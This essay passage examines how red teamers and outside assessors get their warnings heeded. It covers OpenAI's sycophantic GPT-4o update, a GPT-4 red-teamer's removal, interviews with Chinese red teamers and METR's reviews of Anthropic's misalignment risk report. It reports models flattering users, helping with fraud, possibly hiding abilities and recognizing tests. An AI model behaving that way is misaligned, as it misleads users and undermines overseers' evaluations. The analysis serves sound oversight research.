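Critics can also misjudge how they come across. *Speaking Up vs. Being Heard* compares how much employees think they speak up with how much their managers think they do. According to Nieberle and Fladerer's summary, employees whose own estimates were higher than their managers' received worse evaluations. People who pride themselves on being fearless may be especially prone to this mistake.

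### Why people keep quiet

One of Zenko's ten favorite articles on red teaming is *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups* (2010), by James Detert and Linda Treviño. At a high-tech company, they chose four units with very different scores on a staff survey about speaking up, and interviewed 89 people in them. When employees explained why speaking up seemed risky or pointless, they mentioned leaders two to five levels above them nearly as often as their immediate bosses.

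According to Psych Safety's *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups*, a summary of the study, employees thought speaking to their immediate boss was futile about 1.8 times as often as they thought it was unsafe. With more senior leaders, fear was the more common reason for staying silent. Zenko's claim that people mostly keep quiet because speaking up seems pointless therefore fits immediate bosses better than generals and chief executives. Red teams often report to senior leaders, so fearlessness may matter more than his claim implies.

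Much of this fear was automatic deference to authority, regardless of what the leader had done. This may explain why not knowing people's ranks helped the student at the UK Ministry of Defence.

Detert and Treviño also found that hotlines, open-door policies and other official channels can make employees feel less safe, because employees can take them as a sign that speaking up is dangerous. One employee asked, "Who pays the ombudsman's salary?" A red team is also an official channel, and could send the same signal to everyone who isn't on it. But these interviews come from one company, and they can only show what employees believed would happen, not how leaders would have reacted.

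*A Meta-Analysis of Voice and Its Promotive and Prohibitive Forms* (2017) links speaking up to people's dispositions, as well as to their attitudes toward the job, their emotions and beliefs, their leaders' behavior and their surroundings. An organization can therefore try to recruit bolder people or make it easier for its current staff to speak up.

In the studies that Nieberle and Fladerer reviewed, raising warnings tended to leave employees anxious, drained and less likely to speak up again. This may be one reason for the short stays in Israel's Ipcha Mistabra unit. Employees whose ideas were rejected did speak up again if their manager explained the rejection sensitively. When managers accepted an idea and then told the employee to carry it out, the employee often ended up overloaded and regretted speaking up.

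## What the record of AI red teaming shows

Zenko's advice may not suit AI red teamers well, because they mostly attack a model, whereas the employees in the research on voice criticized their own workplaces.

Neither Zenko's 2016 article nor his 2025 article mentions AI. In the first, he wrote that his new findings about how leaders respond to criticism apply mainly to "decision-support red teaming", another name for alternative analysis, and are less useful for physical or cyber break-in tests. In the second, he still distinguished his work from that of hackers.

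He also wrote in 2016 that ideas are harder to red team than operations. Senior leaders will let someone criticize their workflow, but they avoid discussing the assumptions behind it. AI developers may have the same preference. If a tester gets a chatbot to recommend a fatal dose of a medicine, the transcript proves the flaw, and engineers can fix it without anyone admitting to bad judgment. Finesse should matter much more when a tester argues that the company's safety tests are too weak to justify releasing the chatbot in March, because no transcript can settle that question and the tester has to convince the people who chose the release date.

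In practice, a flaw in a model can easily become a challenge to the plan, because fixing it may delay the launch.

### Red teamers in China

Most research on AI red teaming is about methods for testing models. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, studied the testers' workplaces. They interviewed 17 people in China, including staff red teamers, contractors, engineers who doubled as red teamers, and university researchers. More than half had been red teaming for less than a year.

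Eleven participants described testing that began after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before release. Fixing a serious problem found that late requires expensive rework. In 2025, Zenko advised challenging a decision as soon as there is a concept to evaluate.

One contractor said that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that the red team should let the blue team win to avoid trouble later. Another contractor tested a weather prediction system. His team's first results included fake disaster reports with some entertaining touches, which the leaders thought might be good for social media promotion. Then the team found that it could interfere with the system's sensors and that the defenders had no way to fix this. The leaders were furious and ordered the team to stop. Their reaction seems to have changed because the finding was more serious, since nothing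 suggests that the testers had become ruder.

Red teams were also small and junior. In one government project, six junior red teamers faced a blue team of seventeen senior engineers. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns.

These interns seem similar to the student at the UK Ministry of Defence, but she probably had a willing audience. Ren and colleagues found that junior red teamers often met more resistance when they tried to get people to act on their findings. Junior people may find it easier to speak up because they have little to lose, but their low status makes others less likely to listen.

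Some managers left little room for skepticism. An outside expert tested a government chatbot against a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms. At a social media company, four people each monitored part of a keyword list and discussed only those keywords. Even a skeptical tester could have done either job without questioning the list. An engineer at an online retailer explained the thinking behind this sort of compliance, saying the company would not be the least compliant in AI safety but would "aim to be the second least" so that regulators would leave it alone.

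Ren and colleagues also discuss something close to finesse. Designers sometimes win support for an ethical concern by using user research to present it as a business concern. Red teamers found this difficult because they had little contact with users. When interviewers asked red teamers whom they were protecting, they gave vague and inconsistent answers. More tact wouldn't have helped much, because they lacked the information to make a persuasive case.

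These interviews do not represent the leading US labs, or even Chinese companies in general. The researchers found participants through social networks and referrals, and mostly heard the red teamers' side. A boss might have said that the weather team had gone beyond what it was supposed to test.

### The update that felt "slightly off"

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

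OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company came to launch a sycophantic model update. Before each launch, experienced staff spend time talking with the new model, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some of them said that this model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI launched it based on the users' response and later said that "this was the wrong call".

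Like red teamers, these testers had to persuade people to delay a product that looked ready, although OpenAI lists its red team as a separate group.

The testers' message, like the vague report in the hospital example, was weak because nobody could tell from "slightly off" what to fix or how bad the problem was. Ten transcripts of the model encouraging bad decisions would have been harder to overrule. But perhaps the testers had not yet worked out what was bothering them, and a company that asks experienced people for their judgment should expect some hunches.

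The evidence on the other side was also weaker than it looked. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its trials with users relied on similar measures. If people enjoy flattery, they will reward it both in training and in the trials, so the trials were a poor way to catch it. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but no evaluation before launch tracked it.

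OpenAI promised to let problems with a model's behavior block a launch, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the metrics look good. If it keeps that promise, the next tester with a hunch will need less courage and eloquence. However, this account comes from OpenAI, which made the decision, and the company doesn't disclose how many testers were uneasy or how hard they pressed their concerns.

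### Nathan Labenz and GPT-4

In August 2022, OpenAI gave early access to the model it later released as GPT-4 to Waymark, a small company that makes video advertisements. The model astonished Nathan Labenz of Waymark, who asked whether there was a safety review he could join. He then joined the red team.

He told the story more than a year later, in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*. By his account, the red team had about 30 members, only half of them were engaged, and OpenAI gave them little direction or feedback. He worked unpaid for two months, 80 hours a week. The early version of the model attempted any request, however harmful. Late in the project, OpenAI supplied a version that was supposed to refuse dangerous requests, and it failed one of the most obvious tests.

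Labenz told OpenAI that he supported launching GPT-4 because the good would greatly outweigh the bad. He also said that OpenAI was nowhere close to having the model under control, and that without advances in safety the next generation might be too dangerous to release. OpenAI thanked him for the feedback but would not answer when he asked whether the model had to meet any conditions before release, or what would happen if OpenAI couldn't control later models.

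He put this quite skillfully. He conceded what the company most wanted to hear, warned it plainly, and asked questions that someone could have answered. The studies of delivery suggest that such a message should be received fairly well. But he had moved from the model's flaws to the company's plan, and nobody on the red team project seems to have had the authority to discuss it.

Labenz consulted friends in AI safety research, and on their advice he spoke to a member of OpenAI's board. She had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had not used it. Another red teamer told OpenAI about the conversation, and the company removed Labenz from the red team for talking to people outside it. The board member wrote to him that she had heard he was guilty of indiscretions and that she would look into the matter internally.

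Labenz is the only source here for OpenAI's side. The company may have had a legitimate complaint, since he had discussed an unreleased product with friends. He had also bypassed his contacts at the company by going to the board, which Nieberle and Fladerer's review suggests managers find threatening. A more cautious red teamer would have asked OpenAI for permission to approach the board. OpenAI might have refused, and Dzakovic's years of memos to the FAA show that people who stay in the proper channels can be ignored.

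He kept quiet partly because he feared damaging his relationship with OpenAI. In 80,000 Hours' interview with him (2023), he added that telling the story earlier would have felt like an attack on the company. He told it after the board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, because he thought it might help explain the firing. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, cautioned that nearly everyone involved denied that the firing was about any specific disagreement over safety.

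The outcome for safety was mixed. Weeks after removing Labenz, OpenAI launched ChatGPT with a weaker model, and he found its safeguards far more effective than those he had tested. OpenAI later committed to independent audits, which he had recommended in his report, though he does not show that the report influenced the decision. In one of his original tests, the model helped with a fraud, and the same test kept getting that help until a new version of GPT-4 appeared in late 2023. He thought OpenAI could have fixed this at modest cost.

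### METR and Anthropic's safety argument

METR is a nonprofit that assesses the risks of AI models. Its reviews of Anthropic are the closest thing in AI to Zenko's alternative analysis, because they examine the company's reasoning as well as its models.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers whether its models might cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that they pursue goals their developers did not intend. It divides the argument into eight numbered claims, which helps critics because they can accept one and reject another. One claim is that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, and another is that Anthropic has thought of enough of the ways things could go wrong. The report also lists limitations, such as that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

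Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

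Separating the conclusion from the argument was accurate. It was also tactful, because it let Anthropic accept the criticism without conceding that its models were dangerous. But a busy executive may read "we agree" and stop there. If the risk is low because the models have limited capabilities, the reassurance weakens as models improve.

Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after hearing from the company, but these didn't alter any conclusions. They had worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight.

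METR had been blunt before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, on the risk that models would automate research and development, and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Five months later, Anthropic gave METR much more access. There is no evidence that the criticism led to this access, but it evidently didn't prevent it, and METR fared much better than Labenz had.

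The terms for outside assessors have since changed at both companies:

- At Anthropic, six METR staff now have access much like an employee's. The company's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) compares them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. Kanehiro Akinai (2026), the editor of a Japanese news site, reported that the six also received company hardware and a place to work.
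- At OpenAI, four organizations have agreements: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Without the veto, an assessor no longer has to wonder whether a harsh sentence will block the whole report. But redactions can still remove important evidence. On November 5, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it meant to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

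METR had secured the right to disclose that this had happened, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that some evidence is missing, which is much better than not knowing. But they still have to trust METR's judgment of what the evidence shows overall, and METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

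That matters because the two organizations still disagree, and an outsider can't easily judge who is right. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR's staff also run the risk of capture that Zenko warned about, since they need Anthropic's cooperation to see anything.

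### What automation leaves to people

Language models can now do much of the probing, and they have no careers to protect, so this work does not require finding fearless people. Automation can also make up for a small red team. The contractor whose boss wanted the blue team to win told Ren and colleagues that his red team began to lead the exercises after it used ChatGPT to help produce test material. But most of the red teamers they interviewed did not rely on the automated tools then available, which they found inaccurate or poorly suited to their needs.

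People still write the instructions. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, tested how much the instructions matter. They took instructions from five real exercises and rewrote each for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological, and harm to people's autonomy) at three levels of detail, which produced 45 sets. One language model used each set to produce 100 attacks on each of five target models, 22,500 in all. Another model judged whether each attack succeeded, and 20,812 results were usable.

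The kind of harm the instructions told the attacker to look for mattered nearly as much as which model it was attacking. The researchers compared the two effects using odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A typical change in the kind of harm shifted the odds by a factor of about 1.24, and a typical change of target model shifted them by about 1.31. If 17 percent of attacks succeed to begin with, the first factor would raise that to about 20 percent and the second to about 21.

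Instruction length also mattered, and medium-length instructions did worst. That finding is less certain because Feffer and colleagues measured length after rewriting the instructions and did not vary it on purpose. They also studied no human red teamers and relied on a single model to judge success. But the main patterns held when they repeated the experiment with a more advanced model, first as the attacker and then as a target.

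Someone has to decide which harms are worth looking for, and a low count of failures may only mean that the red teamers had poor instructions. For example, OpenAI would not have caught GPT-4o's sycophancy by running its existing evaluations more times, because none of them tracked it.

Automation also changes how a nervous boss might interfere. With human red teamers, he has to hint that the blue team should win, and one of them may tell a researcher about it. With an automated red team, he can approve narrow instructions and receive a reassuring report without anyone having to disobey him or keep a secret. Feffer and colleagues recommend that developers publish their instructions with their results, or at least describe them where the exact text would be dangerous. A skeptic could then object to instructions that are too narrow.

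Models can attack other models, and they can also criticize arguments. Anthropic's August report includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, of its misalignment assessment. Readers would want to know what instructions Claude received and who wrote them.
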